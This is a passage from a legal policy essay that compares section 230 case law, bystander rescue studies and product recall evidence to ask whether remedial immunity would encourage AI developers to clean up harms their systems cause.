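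A neighbouring provision, section 230(c)(1), which defeated Cecilia Barnes's negligence claim against Yahoo, turned out to matter more. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a stranger had posted fake advertisements for offensive T-shirts with Kenneth Zeran's phone number, and Zeran complained that America Online was slow to remove them. A federal appeals court held that (c)(1) protected the company even after it had received his complaint. The court feared that liability after notice would lead services to delete anything anyone complained about and discourage them from screening posts themselves.

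As a result, a service gets the protection of (c)(1) whether or not it tries to clean up. *The Internet Will Not Break* (Citron and Wittes, 2017) argues that courts have extended a law for good samaritans to sites that ignore or even encourage abuse. It proposes protecting only services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses they know cause serious harm. *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (Kosseff, 2019) gives a more favourable account, in which the section let services set and enforce their own standards without having to choose between deleting nothing and deleting anything risky.

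The evidence on whether immunity encourages moderation is mixed. Large services now employ thousands of moderators, which would have been legally dangerous under *Stratton Oakmont*. But they might have moderated heavily under some other rule, because their advertisers dislike appearing beside abuse. Section 230 applies nationwide, so there are no states without it to use for comparison. When Congress narrowed the immunity in 2018 for some claims involving sex trafficking, the classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its personal-advertisements section rather than take the risk of policing it. That suggests liability can make a company withdraw a service instead of cleaning it up, though one company's reaction is weak evidence.

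The two provisions of section 230 correspond to two kinds of immunity for AI developers. Remedial immunity resembles (c)(2) because it protects a company from liability for what it does about a harm, while immunity for the original harm resembles (c)(1), as courts have read it, because it protects the company even if it does nothing. The specimen clause preserves claims for the original harm, so much of the criticism of section 230 would not apply to it. A legislature that combined the clause with broad immunity for the original harm would lose that advantage. In the model, the developer's share of the avoided harm would fall to zero, so it would have no financial reason to clean up.

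Courts have also applied (c)(2) to security software, which is closer to the work of removing a harmful package. In *Zango v. Kaspersky Lab* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that a security firm was immune from a suit over blocking an advertising program on users' computers. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), it refused immunity at an early stage to a firm that had allegedly blocked a competitor's program to harm the competitor's business. Courts would probably be similarly suspicious of a developer that deleted a rival's software during a clean-up.

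### From bystanders to companies

If fear of lawsuits stops companies from helping, an immunity statute should affect them more than it affected the bystanders in the overdose studies. Many of those bystanders had probably never heard of the law, whereas a company's lawyers will read it before its engineers act. A company can also estimate its liability. But it can buy insurance too, and an insured company may have less to fear in the first place.

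The rescuers Hyman describes risked their lives for strangers, and nobody should expect a company to take similar risks with its shareholders' money. But a company that created the danger has reasons to repair it that a bystander lacks, including its liability for the original harm and its need to keep customers. Unlike most bystanders, it also has a reason to hide the danger.

Recalls offer more direct evidence about companies. A generous offer may achieve little if the company can't find the owners. Spier describes how the shop chain Williams-Sonoma learnt in 2000 that some gas grills it had sold could not be turned off reliably. It used credit-card records to contact nearly 1,000 buyers and offered a refund of the $200 price plus a $50 gift certificate. It got back all but two of the grills before anyone had been hurt. BernzOmatic recalled its gas heaters in 1987, after almost 40 people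 had died. It offered $250 for heaters that had cost $35, yet over 7,000 of the 40,000 stayed in use.

More systematic studies suggest that cost affects who starts a recall. According to Spier, manufacturers start about 80% of American car recalls and the government starts the rest. Rupp and Taylor (2002) found that manufacturers were more likely to start the cheaper recalls, while the government was more likely to start the large ones. This is what the model predicts for a company that compares its own costs and benefits. Unlike most AI developers, however, car makers face a regulator that can order a recall.

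Damage to a company's reputation may discourage it from intervening more than the cost of the repair or the liability for it. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found that shareholders in drug and car companies lost much more than the direct cost of a recall, although Hoffer and colleagues (1988) criticised that result. If investors react the same way to AI incidents, remedial immunity would remove only a small part of a developer's reluctance to intervene.

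The 2026 incidents support the same conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic shut down tests and warned victims without any remedial immunity, and OpenAI later attributed its slow warning in Australia to incomplete information, not to the risk of suits over a faulty repair. But companies do not always give their real reasons, and two developers under intense public scrutiny may behave better than a small, unwatched one.

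The mine clean-up programme might eventually show how organisations respond to an immunity with a duty to finish, but one permit is too few to judge by. The two lapses in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act's immunity may provide a better test. If fear of lawsuits governs what companies do, they should have shared less threat data during the lapses. Researchers would have to allow for the federal shutdown, which may itself have disrupted sharing, and for companies that kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively.
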